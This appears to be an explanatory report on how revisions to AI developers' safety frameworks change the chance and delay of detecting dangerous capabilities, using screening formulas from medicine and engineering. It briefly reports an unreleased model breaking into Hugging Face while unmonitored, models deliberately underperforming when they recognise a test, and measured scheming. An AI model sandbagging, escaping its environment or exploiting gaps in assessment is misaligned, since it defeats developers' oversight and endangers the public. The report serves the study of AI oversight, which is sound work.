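# Judging whether a safety framework revision makes dangerous AI capabilities likelier to go undetected

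## What developers promise to test, and how a revision can change it

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on testing its models for dangerous capabilities and on what it will do if it finds them. These capabilities include helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research, all of which could contribute to harm on a very large scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

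Safety frameworks were voluntary at first. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. But developers still choose most of the thresholds and tests, and they can change them by revising the text. A revision is any change to the text, from a corrected typo to a complete rewrite. Revisions are frequent; Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

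### The frameworks in force in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) appears to be 3.4, in effect since 8 July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is at version 3.1, dated 17 April.

OpenAI's position is less settled. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. On 18 August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems being built (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Six weeks later, it was still working on a framework for its newer practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. No successor seems to have appeared since, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model, released on 3 September,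 applies the existing thresholds, so version 2 remains in force. OpenAI also has a separate Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet Californian and European requirements. At that time, OpenAI (2026) still described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation.

METR's overview is a useful starting point for the other companies, but METR compiled it a year ago, and its version numbers for Anthropic and Google are out of date.

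### Why everything depends on noticing

Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger protections. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives a novice, which OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. A model at that level needs tighter security, as well as safeguards against misuse before outside users get access. At the higher "Critical" level, the safeguards must also be in place during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified them.

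A crossing is the moment a model's true ability first reaches a threshold, whether or not anyone notices. Ability builds up over a training run that may last months, and nothing marks the crossing, so the developer learns of it by testing or by accident. The promised safeguards therefore begin when somebody concludes that the model has become dangerous, which may be long after the crossing.

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A missed capability threshold does harm in the same way, by leaving a protection off because of a mistaken belief about what a model can do, though Constantin does not report that a formal assessment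 had cleared this model. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models at least as capable as Sol, another of its models, so the protection still depends on someone judging which models those are.

### One assessment from start to finish

A capability assessment is a round of tests meant to show whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Google describes the sequence in some detail.

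A commitment to test starts with a trigger, the condition that makes an assessment due. Common triggers are a rise in compute, a set number of months passing, or a planned release. Google's trigger is the first external deployment of a new frontier model, though Google may skip the assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers. A later version of the same model needs a new assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or clearly better performance, and if Google also believes the gain could undermine its earlier case that the risks were acceptable.

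Developers then have to decide which version of a model to test, because the model changes throughout training and they save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. After a round of post-training, the training that follows a model's main run, Google compares newer checkpoints with the last one it fully assessed. It looks at their origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and may run a light version of the dangerous-capability tests. If a newer checkpoint shows no material gain, the old assessment still applies.

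Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability in a test, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts, fine-tuning or more computing time. A model that fails a task when asked once, in plain words, may manage it on the tenth attempt with a code interpreter. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the model can do when used with skill and resources. Google acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a capability than Google puts into assessing the risk, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative. However, it commits only to "seek to apply" appropriate tools and computing time.

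Google calls its tests early warning evaluations. It compares the results with an alert threshold, which it sets to give warning that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. The longer the gap between assessments, the more the model can improve, so the lower the score that should trigger an alert. A revision that lengthens the gap without lowering the threshold reduces the safety margin, even though the sentence about alert thresholds is unchanged.

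Finally, if a model reaches the alert threshold, Google's staff, with outside experts as needed, judge how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually consists of stronger protections. If they find that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, they may instead reset the alert threshold. This can be reasonable, because an easy test stops being informative once every new model passes it, but it means Google can respond to a warning by changing the threshold that triggered it.

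OpenAI took the later steps publicly with Astra. In August 2026 it had preliminary evidence that the model might meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. After further evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold because, given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. There is no record of when Astra first crossed the threshold, and OpenAI may not know.

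### The five parts a revision can alter

The sequence leaves a developer five things to adjust.

One commitment a revision can change is the compute spacing, which is how far a model may grow before another assessment is due. Developers can measure this growth in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Gains in compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply, so in Anthropic's example, a threefold increase in each makes a ninefold increase in effective compute. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment at every fourfold increase, which a developer would reach by doubling both.

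A developer can also schedule assessments at fixed intervals, or do them when it judges that a model has changed enough to need one. Anthropic now does some of each. It publishes a Risk Report, which sets out its evidence and reasoning about its models, every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it determines that a newly released model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly. Outsiders can check the date of a report, but it is much harder for them to tell whether a developer failed to make a judgement when it should have.

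Frameworks also differ in which models they cover and at what stage: during training, before the company's own staff use them, or only before release. OpenAI commits to testing models both during development and before deployment. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover a model that only its staff can use if the company has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks, of certain kinds, than the models in earlier reports. This includes, at a minimum, any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

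The fourth part is the elicitation effort. A framework can specify how much effort testers must make, or it can describe a standard and let testers decide how much effort meets it. Anthropic first set a figure of 1% of compute, then replaced it with a general requirement to match the effort it expects from potential adversaries.

Finally, a revision can change how many tasks a test includes, how many attempts the model gets at each, and what score counts as a warning. A dangerous model can score below the warning level by chance if there are few tasks, and it will do so every time if that level is set too high.

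Not every framework has a rule on each of these. METR found passages on the timing of evaluations in nine of the twelve frameworks and on elicitation in seven. Where a framework has no rule, the developer can test less without revising the text, so reviewers will have no edit to examine.

Moving the capability threshold itself is a different kind of change. In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research so that it would not count as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up the work while the overall rate of progress stayed constant or slowed. People may well object to changing what counts as a crossing, but the change does not by itself make the tests worse at detecting capabilities.

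### Missed, late, or ignored

Things can go wrong in three ways once a model has crossed a threshold. The developer may never notice, and release the model believing it is harmless. It may notice late, after the model has spent weeks or months under protections meant for a weaker model. Or it may notice promptly and fail to act.

Missing a capability threshold crossing or noticing it late is a failure of detection, but failing to act on it is a separate problem, which a revision can make likelier without changing any tests. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Since the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole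 industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Someone could reasonably see this as a large loss of safety, but it affects what happens after a dangerous capability is detected, so a reviewer who treats it as a detection problem will argue about the wrong evidence.

Three quantities describe detection. Sensitivity is the probability that a single assessment raises a warning when the model has crossed the threshold. Detection probability is the probability that the developer, using its whole testing arrangement, notices a crossing within a stated period, for example before it puts the model to use. Detection delay is the time between a crossing and the assessment that detects it. If a model crosses the threshold on 1 March, the April assessment misses it and the July assessment detects it, the delay runs from March to July. Whether the April miss did any harm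 depends largely on what the developer did with the model between April and July.

### Two edits that look alike

If a framework calls for an assessment every three months, changing "three" to "six" looks like a real weakening of the commitment, because a model that crosses a capability threshold just after one assessment could then go unexamined for six months. Adding that the three months run from the day the previous assessment ended looks like a clarification. A single revision can do both, as when Anthropic (2026) clarified an ambiguous interval and extended it from three months to six.

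The screener is the person or body that checks whether a revision reduces safety and needs fuller review. At Anthropic, this could be the Board, which approves changes to the policy. A screener who had only the old and new wording could misjudge both of these edits.

Suppose each assessment takes six weeks, and staff used to count the three months from the day the previous one began. New assessments then started every 13 weeks. Under the added sentence, they start every 19 weeks, so a note that looks harmless lengthens the cycle by almost half. Now suppose the developer also assesses every model before release and releases one every two months. Releases then always trigger an assessment before the calendar rule does, so doubling the interval changes nothing at that pace. If releases slow down enough, the longer interval starts to matter, perhaps a year after people have stopped thinking about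 the edit.

A developer's own description of a change is only partly helpful. Anthropic wrote on its website that neither of two updates in April 2026 significantly changed the substance of its policy. In the policy's changelog, it described the changes as mostly clarifications but added that the one to the automated research threshold involved "some substantive changes". These descriptions need not be in bad faith, since people who know what they meant by a sentence tend to see a rewording as a clarification, even when an outsider who had read the old sentence differently sees a new rule.

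To tell the two kinds of edit apart, a screener needs facts that the text usually leaves out, such as how long a round of testing takes, how staff counted the interval before the revision, and which trigger tends to come first. The screener can then compare the assessments that would have happened under the old text with those that will happen under the new one.

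## How to express detection as a probability and a delay

Once a screener knows which assessments would happen under the old text and which under the new, they can use a small model to turn each schedule into a detection probability and a detection delay. To begin with, suppose assessments come every T months, each has sensitivity s, and a crossing is equally likely at any point between two assessments.

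Doctors and engineers have used models of this kind for decades, because a tumour or a seized safety valve can also go unnoticed until someone checks. Lincoln and Weiss (1964), in *A Statistical Evaluation of Recurrent Medical Examinations*, compared schedules for finding diseases that start without symptoms, and allowed for examinations that miss them. Prorok (1976), in *The theory of periodic screening I*, derived the proportion of hidden cases that regular screening detects and how long before symptoms it detects them.

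### The average delay

If a crossing is equally likely at any point in the T months between assessments, the next assessment comes T/2 months after it on average. With a perfect test, that would be the whole delay.

An imperfect test misses with probability 1 − s, and each miss costs another full interval. If every miss is independent of the one before, the chance of waiting at least one extra interval is 1 − s, the chance of waiting at least two is (1 − s)², and so on. This series adds up to an average of (1 − s)/s further intervals. The mean delay is therefore:

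T/2 + T(1 − s)/s = T(1/s − 1/2)

With assessments every three months and s = 0.8, the mean delay is 2.25 months. Out of 100 crossings, the first assessment detects 80, after 1.5 months on average, and the second detects 16, after 4.5 months on average. The other four take more than six months to detect. Doubling the interval doubles all of these times, so the mean delay becomes 4.5 months.

Mao, Nyström and Jonsson (2020), in *Breast cancer screening with mammography in women aged 40–49 years*, built the same assumptions into a simulation. They spread tumours evenly across the screening interval and gave each screen a fixed chance of missing a tumour, regardless of earlier results. In their example, a tumour is detectable for 2.4 years before it causes symptoms, screening is every 21 months, and sensitivity is 70%. The cancers that screening caught in the simulation were found an average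 of 16.9 months before symptoms. A hand calculation with the same assumptions also gives 16.9 months.

The formula also ranks schedules well. *Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies* simulated an 80-day semester at a college with 5,000 students and compared several testing regimes for COVID-19.

| Testing regime | Mean delay from the formula (days) | Simulated infections |
|---|---|---|
| Daily, 90% sensitive | 0.6 | 149 |
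| Daily, 70% sensitive | 0.9 | 162 |
| Every 2 days, 70% sensitive | 1.9 | 243 |
| Every 3 days, 70% sensitive | 2.8 | 379 |
| Weekly, 90% sensitive | 4.3 | 1,118 |
| Weekly, 70% sensitive | 6.5 | 1,840 |

The formula puts the six regimes in the same order as the full simulation, although it contains nothing about how a virus spreads. It also shows why the mediocre test every three days did better than the good test every week. But infections rose faster than the delay did, because each undetected case infected others. The harm from an undetected AI capability may also accelerate, depending on what people do with the model before the capability is detected, but the formula cannot show this.

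### The chance of detection within a window

A detection probability needs a stated period, the window W, which starts at the crossing. If W is no longer than T, the interval between assessments, the chance that an assessment falls inside the window is W/T. That assessment detects the capability with probability s, so the probability of detection within the window is s × W/T.

With a window of three months and s = 0.8, assessments every three months give a 0.80 probability of detection, because one always falls inside the window. If the interval grows to six months, only half of all windows contain an assessment, so the probability drops to 0.40, and even a perfect test would reach only 0.50.

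*Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance* (Cameron, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) uses the same product for outbreaks of animal disease. If vets want to catch an outbreak within seven days but test every four weeks, they will test an affected farm in time only 25% of the time, however good their laboratory is. The full formula has a third factor, the share of farms under surveillance. In one example, a weekly survey of poultry barns has a sensitivity of 95% and a 71% chance of testing an infected barn within the five-day target. But the survey covers only 100 of 233,770 barns, so it would catch just 0.029% of new outbreaks in time. For AI, the third factor is the share of models that a framework covers.

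In medicine, the disease sets the window. Mao and colleagues use "sojourn time" for the period in which a tumour is detectable but has not yet caused symptoms. Maintenance engineers have a similar concept, "delay time", which runs from when a hidden defect appears to when it causes a failure. *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (2019) traces the delay time model to work by Christer in 1982 and by Christer and Waller in 1984. Despite its name, delay time corresponds to the window W rather than to the detection delay.

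An AI capability has no such natural period, so somebody has to choose one. It could end when the developer's staff start using the model, or when the public gets access. Cameron and colleagues call the time frame the hardest part of defining early detection, even for diseases with a known incubation period. They also count the delay as over only when somebody can act on the result. If a round of AI testing takes six weeks to run and write up, the delay should include those weeks, but the formula omits them.

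Two revisions that reduce the probability of detection equally can lengthen the delay by different amounts. Suppose a developer keeps its three-month interval but switches to a cheaper test, which lowers sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.4. The probability of detection within three months drops to 0.40, as it did when the interval doubled. But the mean delay rises to six months, compared with 4.5 for the longer interval, because a less sensitive test is more likely to miss the same crossing repeatedly.

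### Misses that repeat

Both formulas assume that each assessment has an independent chance of detecting the capability. This is reasonable when misses are random, as when a model that solves a task four times out of five happens to fail during the assessment.

Other misses are systematic, so running the same test again will not correct them. If the testers never give the model a tool it needs, it will fail every time. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) lists as one of the obstacles.

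To include them, let c be the share of crossings that a method cannot see however often the developer repeats it, and let s now mean the sensitivity for the crossings it can see. Then k assessments detect a share of:

(1 − c)(1 − (1 − s)^k)

With c = 0.3 and s = 0.9, one assessment detects 63% of crossings and two detect 69%. More assessments can't raise this above 70%. But if the developer improves the method so that c falls to 0.1, a single assessment detects 81%.

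The estimated effect of dropping a second assessment depends heavily on whether misses are independent. If one assessment detects 0.63 of crossings and misses are independent, a second raises the figure to 0.86, so dropping it lowers detection by 23 percentage points. If misses are mostly systematic, as in the example, dropping it lowers detection by only six points. A screener cannot tell from the results of a single round which is true.

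More frequent testing helps catch crossings that earlier tests missed by chance, but catching those that the method systematically misses requires a better method. Frequent testing also shortens the wait for the first assessment after a crossing, which speeds up detection of the crossings that the method can detect.

Engineers who test safety equipment make the same distinction. A plant may test an emergency shutdown valve by closing it partway, which avoids stopping production. This shows whether the valve is stuck, but not whether it leaks when fully shut. *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, divides hidden faults into those a test can reveal and those it cannot. The second kind may stay hidden for the system's whole life unless there is an emergency or a complete overhaul. In one of their examples, a yearly test can reveal 80% of faults, and an overhaul every ten years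 finds the rest. On average, the first group stays hidden for half a year and the second for five years, so the average across all faults is 1.4 years. Testing twice as often would reduce this only to 1.2 years, while keeping the yearly test and raising its coverage to 90% would reduce it to 0.95 years.

AI developers have no routine equivalent of the overhaul. A crossing that their usual method cannot detect may stay hidden until someone tries a much more thorough method or the model causes an incident. The delay formula therefore applies only to crossings the usual method can detect, and a screener needs to state separately what share of crossings that method will never detect.

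A calculation by Bova and colleagues shows that the delay alone can be misleading. They put dangers on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and assume that a model's ability rises by one level per step. With a weak but evenly spread set of tests, the chance of never detecting the crossing is just under 0.1, and the average delay for detected crossings is 1.5 steps. When the tests become sparse above level 6, the chance of never detecting the crossing rises to 0.4, yet the average delay falls to 1.27 steps, because many of the slow detections have become misses and no longer count towards the average.

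### How often misses repeat in practice

Medical studies can measure this, because doctors can find out later who was ill. Gerrard, Maeda and colleagues (2023), in *Double faecal immunochemical testing in patients with symptoms suspicious of colorectal cancer*, studied a test for hidden blood in stool. Patients took it twice, about two weeks apart, and then had a bowel examination regardless of the results.

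Among the 2,637 patients who completed both tests, 97 had an advanced adenoma, a growth that may become cancerous. The first test caught 55 of these and missed 42. If all the misses had been bad luck, the second test should have caught about 24 of the 42, but it caught 11. Fitting the formula to these results gives c = 0.29 and s = 0.8, close to the invented numbers above. The pattern was similar for cancers, though there were too few to say much. The first test missed six out of 88, and the second found three of those six, where independent misses would predict five or six.

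A wider review, *Repeat Faecal Immunochemical Testing for Colorectal Cancer Detection* (Gerrard, Garau and colleagues, 2024), found large differences between studies. A second test reduced missed cancers and advanced adenomas combined by a median of only 12.7%, but in four of the five studies where the first test had missed any cancers, the second found at least half of them. In the few studies that used three tests, missed cancers and adenomas fell by 33% to 47% compared with one test. This suggests that the model's hard ceiling is too simple, and that some cases are hard to detect rather than undetectable.

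At the other extreme, repeating a test can eliminate almost all misses. People with severe brain injuries may respond to a doctor one day and not the next. *Estimating the Minimal Number of Repeated Examinations for Random Responsiveness* found that five or six examinations, depending on the type of injury, were enough to bring the rate of missed diagnoses below one in 10,000.

A miss can also stop being systematic as the hidden problem grows. *The detectability of breast cancer by screening mammography* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and Zappa, 1995) reviewed the earlier mammograms of 134 women whose cancers were found after a negative result. In 12% of cases, the reader had overlooked suspicious signs or the image was poor, and another 26% showed minimal signs. In 54%, the earlier image showed nothing. Rereading that image would not have helped these women, but a new one a year later might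 have, because some of the tumours would have grown large enough to see. A further 7% of the cancers did not show up on a mammogram even at diagnosis, so more frequent mammograms would not have found them.

AI models improve from one version to the next, so a test that misses a model just above the threshold may catch its more capable successor. Bova and colleagues make a related modelling assumption, that repeating the same tests gives new information only about the levels of danger that the AI model has reached since the last round. Frequent assessment therefore has some value even when the method has blind spots, but only if the hidden ability is growing into a range that the method can detect.

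### What developers know and what they have to guess

The interval T is the easiest quantity to establish. If a framework sets a fixed schedule, a screener can read T from the text. Otherwise, the screener can estimate it from the dates of past assessments. W is a choice, so the screener mainly needs to state it openly.

Sensitivity is much harder to estimate. Bova and colleagues considered inferring it from evaluations published by METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models, and concluded that this was "challenging". METR had reported how often a model completed various tasks, and Apollo how often a model schemed, meaning that it pursued its own aims through deception. Neither number is the probability that a test would catch a model that had crossed a threshold. To measure that directly, testers would need a set of models they already knew were dangerous.

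Medical researchers handle a similar problem by counting the cases that a test missed. *A note on the catch-up time method* explains that the detection rate in a screening programme is the prevalence of the disease multiplied by the sensitivity of the test, so a low rate could mean either that few people are ill or that the test misses many who are. Cancers that appear after a negative test help to distinguish these possibilities. *Recovery of the breast screening programme following pandemic-related delays* treats cancers diagnosed in the first year after a screen as ones that the screen missed, and estimates a sensitivity of 0.92 for the UK programme.

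AI developers could count the dangerous capabilities that users or outside researchers discover after an assessment has found none. This would be useful, but the numbers would be small, and the count would leave out capabilities that nobody had discovered yet. A tumour usually causes symptoms eventually, whereas a dangerous AI capability may go unnoticed until somebody misuses it.

Another approach is to use two sets of testers. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) shows that the true number of defects cannot be estimated from the number one inspector finds if that inspector's detection rate is unknown. Ten detected defects might be ten out of 11 or ten out of 50. Two independent inspections make it possible to estimate both the true number and each inspector's detection rate. But two AI teams that use the same prompts and tools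 are not independent. They will tend to miss the same things, and their agreement will make both teams' detection rates look higher than they are, so a second team is much more informative if it works differently from the first.

The blind share c is probably the least certain quantity. Even the chemical industry has little data on it, though its engineers can take a valve apart to see what a test missed. In *PFD Calculation Considering Imperfect Proof Tests*, Gabriel, Hildebrandt and Menck (2016) call it "overly optimistic" for many applications to assume that a test reveals every hidden fault. They also report that few manufacturers state how many faults their recommended tests reveal.

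The assumption that crossings are spread evenly over time is also a guess. A developer's models may improve in jumps, with each big training run. The real delays will then be shorter than the formula predicts if the developer always assesses a model soon after such a run, and longer if it tends to assess models just before one.

### Why the direction can be clear when the size is not

A screener can often reach a firm conclusion despite this uncertainty. If a revision doubles the interval T and changes nothing else, the probability of detection, s × W/T, halves whatever the value of s, as long as the window W is no longer than the old interval. With a three-month window, lengthening the interval from three months to six reduces the probability from 0.80 to 0.40 if s is 0.8, and from 0.20 to 0.10 if s is 0.2. The blind share doesn't affect the ratio either. The screener can therefore say that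 the revision halves the chance of detection within three months, but not whether the drop is 40 percentage points or 10.

A revision that lengthens the interval between tests but also promises better tests is harder to judge. Suppose the interval doubles from three months to six and misses are independent. If the old sensitivity was 0.5, raising it to 0.8 keeps the mean delay at 4.5 months. If the old sensitivity was already 0.8, no improvement can make up for the longer interval, because even a perfect test every six months has a mean delay of three months, compared with 2.25 before. The conclusion therefore depends on the old sensitivity, which the developer probably does not know.

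It can also depend on the window. In the following example, s is 0.9 for the crossings that each method can see.

| Schedule and method | Detected within 3 months | Detected within 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3 months, c = 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Every 6 months, c = 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Every 6 months, c = 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.81 |

With the same method, the longer interval is worse over both three and six months, but with the better method it is worse only over three months and better over six. If the developer's staff will be using the model within three months, the revision makes a dangerous capability likelier to go unnoticed before then, and the improvement over six months comes too late to help. A screener who chooses the window after seeing these numbers could justify either verdict, so it is important to choose it beforehand, based on when people will start using the model.

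## Spacing assessments by training compute

A developer can promise a new assessment whenever the training compute of its models has grown by a set factor, rather than after a fixed number of months. Faster progress then leads to more frequent assessments. Three of the earliest safety frameworks included such a rule, with factors of two, four and six. None of the three companies seems to have one today.

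### How developers measure growth

Developers can easily count raw training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model, but they have to estimate effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms. In its first policy, Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in training technique. The company estimated it by tracking measures such as loss on a test set, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

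A developer could train several models of different sizes with its old methods and plot each one's loss against its compute. When it trains a new model with better methods, it measures the loss and uses the curve to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match it. Suppose the new model used twice as much compute as the last model assessed, but the old methods would have needed six times as much. Effective compute has risen sixfold, so a rule requiring an assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute would make one due, even though raw compute has only doubled.

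This involves a lot of judgement, partly because the curve of loss against compute is shallow. If each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, a threefold increase lowers it by 5.3% and a fourfold increase by 6.7%. Whether an assessment is due therefore depends on a small difference in loss, which the choice of test text could easily produce. The developer also chooses which older models to include, and usually has to extend the curve beyond the sizes it has data for.

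Companies have also defined the measure differently. Google used scaling laws, the observed patterns in how models improve with size, to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute into one number. It estimated that a sixfold increase in that number would mean a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger. In October 2024, Anthropic switched to measuring it with automated tests in areas relevant to the risks. OpenAI used the measure in its first framework without defining it. Two developers could therefore apply the same fourfold rule to the same model and disagree about whether an assessment was due.

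Outsiders can rarely settle such a disagreement. Anthropic now lists a model's architecture, cost and size among the confidential details that its external reviewers may not disclose.

Measuring a model partway through training is harder still. Anthropic warned in 2023 that performance may not rise in line with compute during a run, and that an unfinished model has not yet had all its fine-tuning. An assessment at that point may underestimate the finished model's capabilities.

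### Two promises and an aim

Anthropic's rule, from September 2023, was the firmest of the three. Anthropic said it "will conduct an evaluation" after every fourfold jump in effective compute, even during a training run. It expected that more dangerous models might need an evaluation at every doubling.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) promised to run evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, before, during and after training. It added that this "would include whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". OpenAI's summary of the framework, as quoted by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, said more definitely that OpenAI would evaluate all its frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs".

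Google DeepMind's May 2024 rule was only an aim: "We are aiming to evaluate our models every 6x in effective compute". Google hoped to have the whole framework working by early 2025.

At least one news report presented this aim as a rule. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, wrote that the company would re-evaluate its models every time training compute increased sixfold, and left out the adjustment for better algorithms. A screener who relied on that report would mistake Google's later decision to drop the aim for a broken promise.

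### What the multiples mean in practice

Because growth multiplies, the number of assessments depends on logarithms. If models grow by a factor of G and an assessment is due at every factor of m, the number of assessments is:

log G / log m

A sixfold rule is therefore about 2.6 times as sparse as a twofold rule, rather than three times.

A screener needs an annual growth rate to convert this into months. The table treats the ninefold growth in Anthropic's example as a year's progress, which is an illustration rather than a measurement. It also shows 81-fold growth, which Anthropic describes as a doubling of that pace.

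| Assessment due at every | Assessments in a hundredfold scale-up | Months apart at 9x a year | Months apart at 81x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6.6 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 4x | 3.3 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 6x | 2.6 | 9.8 | 4.9 |

When training compute grows faster, a compute rule shortens the time between assessments without anyone having to revise the framework. This is its main advantage over a fixed schedule, and it matters most when AI systems are speeding up AI research.

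How late a warning comes depends on the multiple and on how far below the capability threshold developers set their tests to trigger. Anthropic aimed for a safety buffer of 6x, meaning that the tests should trigger when the model's effective compute was still about a sixfold increase away from the threshold. Suppose a model is just below the warning level at one assessment, and its effective compute has grown fourfold by the next. It is now past the warning level, but its effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before it reaches the capability threshold. At ninefold growth a year, this leaves just over two months to finish the tests and respond.

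Google wanted tests that it was confident a model would pass before it came within 6x of the critical level, which gives a buffer of at least 6x. Assessments are also 6x apart, so if the buffer is exactly 6x, a model that reaches the warning level just after one assessment won't be assessed again until just as it becomes dangerous.

More frequent assessments also give more chances to detect a model that has passed the warning level. Suppose the buffer is 6x, each assessment has an 80% chance of detecting such a model, and misses are independent. The buffer fits two or three assessments under a twofold rule, one or two under a fourfold rule, and one under a sixfold rule. The chance of a warning before the model reaches the threshold is 98% with the twofold rule, 85% with the fourfold rule and 80% with the sixfold rule. Moving from 2x to 4x therefore reduces that chance much more than moving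 from 4x to 6x.

If the method cannot detect 30% of dangerous models, these figures fall to 69%, 59% and 56%, and fixing the method would raise them more than tightening the rule would.

A screener who sees a change in the multiple should therefore also look for the buffer. Raising the multiple from 4x to 6x removes all the spare time if the buffer stays at 6x, but keeps the original margin of 1.5 if the buffer is widened to 9x.

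### The argument for testing at every doubling

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, gave OpenAI feedback on its first framework and praised the twofold rule as a substantial improvement on Anthropic's fourfold one. It argued that abilities can appear quickly, citing work by Olsson and colleagues on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. According to SaferAI, this ability emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute and substantially changed the risks. SaferAI concluded that something could conceivably change the risks over a threefold increase or less, which would make Anthropic's spacing potentially unsafe.

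SaferAI's argument that 4x is too wide depends on a faster jump that it calls conceivable, rather than on the fivefold example it cites. If an ability emerges over a fivefold increase in compute, assessments 4x apart will always include at least one within that range, so testers would have a chance to see the ability emerging. If it emerges over a threefold increase, there is about a 21% chance that the whole change happens between two assessments. Assessments 2x apart would always include at least one within the threefold range.

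In-context learning is also a general skill, and the jump that Olsson and colleagues described came early in training, when a model is still far too weak to be dangerous. The jump shows that an ability can appear quickly, but it doesn't show how often dangerous abilities appear that way.

Some apparent jumps may also come from gradual improvement. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If its success rate on each step rises from 70% to 80%, 90% and then 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 3% to 11%, 35% and 60%. Testers who score only complete successes will see a sudden jump that they could have anticipated by scoring each step. The jump is still real for someone trying to misuse the model, because nine correct steps out of ten may be useless to them.

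If capabilities rise smoothly enough to forecast, a developer could test less often at first and more often as a model nears a threshold. SaferAI suggests, as a tentative guess, that scaling laws for dangerous capabilities might be the most promising way to predict when a model will reach one. Anthropic said it would make internal forecasts before each training run, but that these were not hard commitments.

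Forecasting can't fully replace frequent tests, because the trigger for assessments relies on smooth progress. If a dangerous ability jumps while loss falls steadily, effective compute will show nothing unusual and won't trigger an extra assessment. Neither the example of in-context learning nor the possibility of smooth progress shows how close together assessments should be. A better reason for the twofold rule is that it gives an imperfect test more chances to detect a dangerous ability before a model reaches the threshold, which is useful even if abilities never jump.

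### How the fourfold and sixfold rules disappeared

Google was the first to drop its number, the sixfold increase in compute that set its testing schedule. Version 2.0 of its framework, dated 4 February 2025, said instead that Google intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional increase in capability. The sixfold schedule may never have operated as written, since Google had hoped to have the first version of the framework working by early 2025. Google explained some of its other changes in footnotes, such as removing autonomy as a separate risk area, but it added no footnote explaining the change to testing.

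After the change, Google also no longer said how much a model could grow before the next evaluation, so outsiders could not work out how large the safety buffer needed to be. The current version of Google's framework has no compute multiple either.

Anthropic weakened its rule before dropping it. In October 2024, it introduced a preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needed a full one. A model needed the full assessment if it had at least four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other techniques had accumulated. Anthropic said a model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the official responsible for the policy could still order a full assessment.

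Anthropic's 2023 and 2024 texts both used a fourfold increase in compute as the threshold, so a screener who checked only whether the number had changed would miss a change in how it was applied. The 2023 text required an evaluation after every fourfold increase, whereas the 2024 text required a full assessment only once a preliminary one had found such an increase. Anthropic promised to run preliminary assessments "routinely" and "as needed". If it ran one when a model's compute had grown 3.5-fold since the last full assessment and the next when it had grown sevenfold, it could follow the policy and still have a sevenfold gap between full assessments.

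METR found that Anthropic's policy still contained the fourfold rule in December 2025. By July 2026, the policy relied on reports every three to six months and on Anthropic's judgement about which models were significantly more capable. Anthropic probably removed the rule in the February 2026 rewrite.

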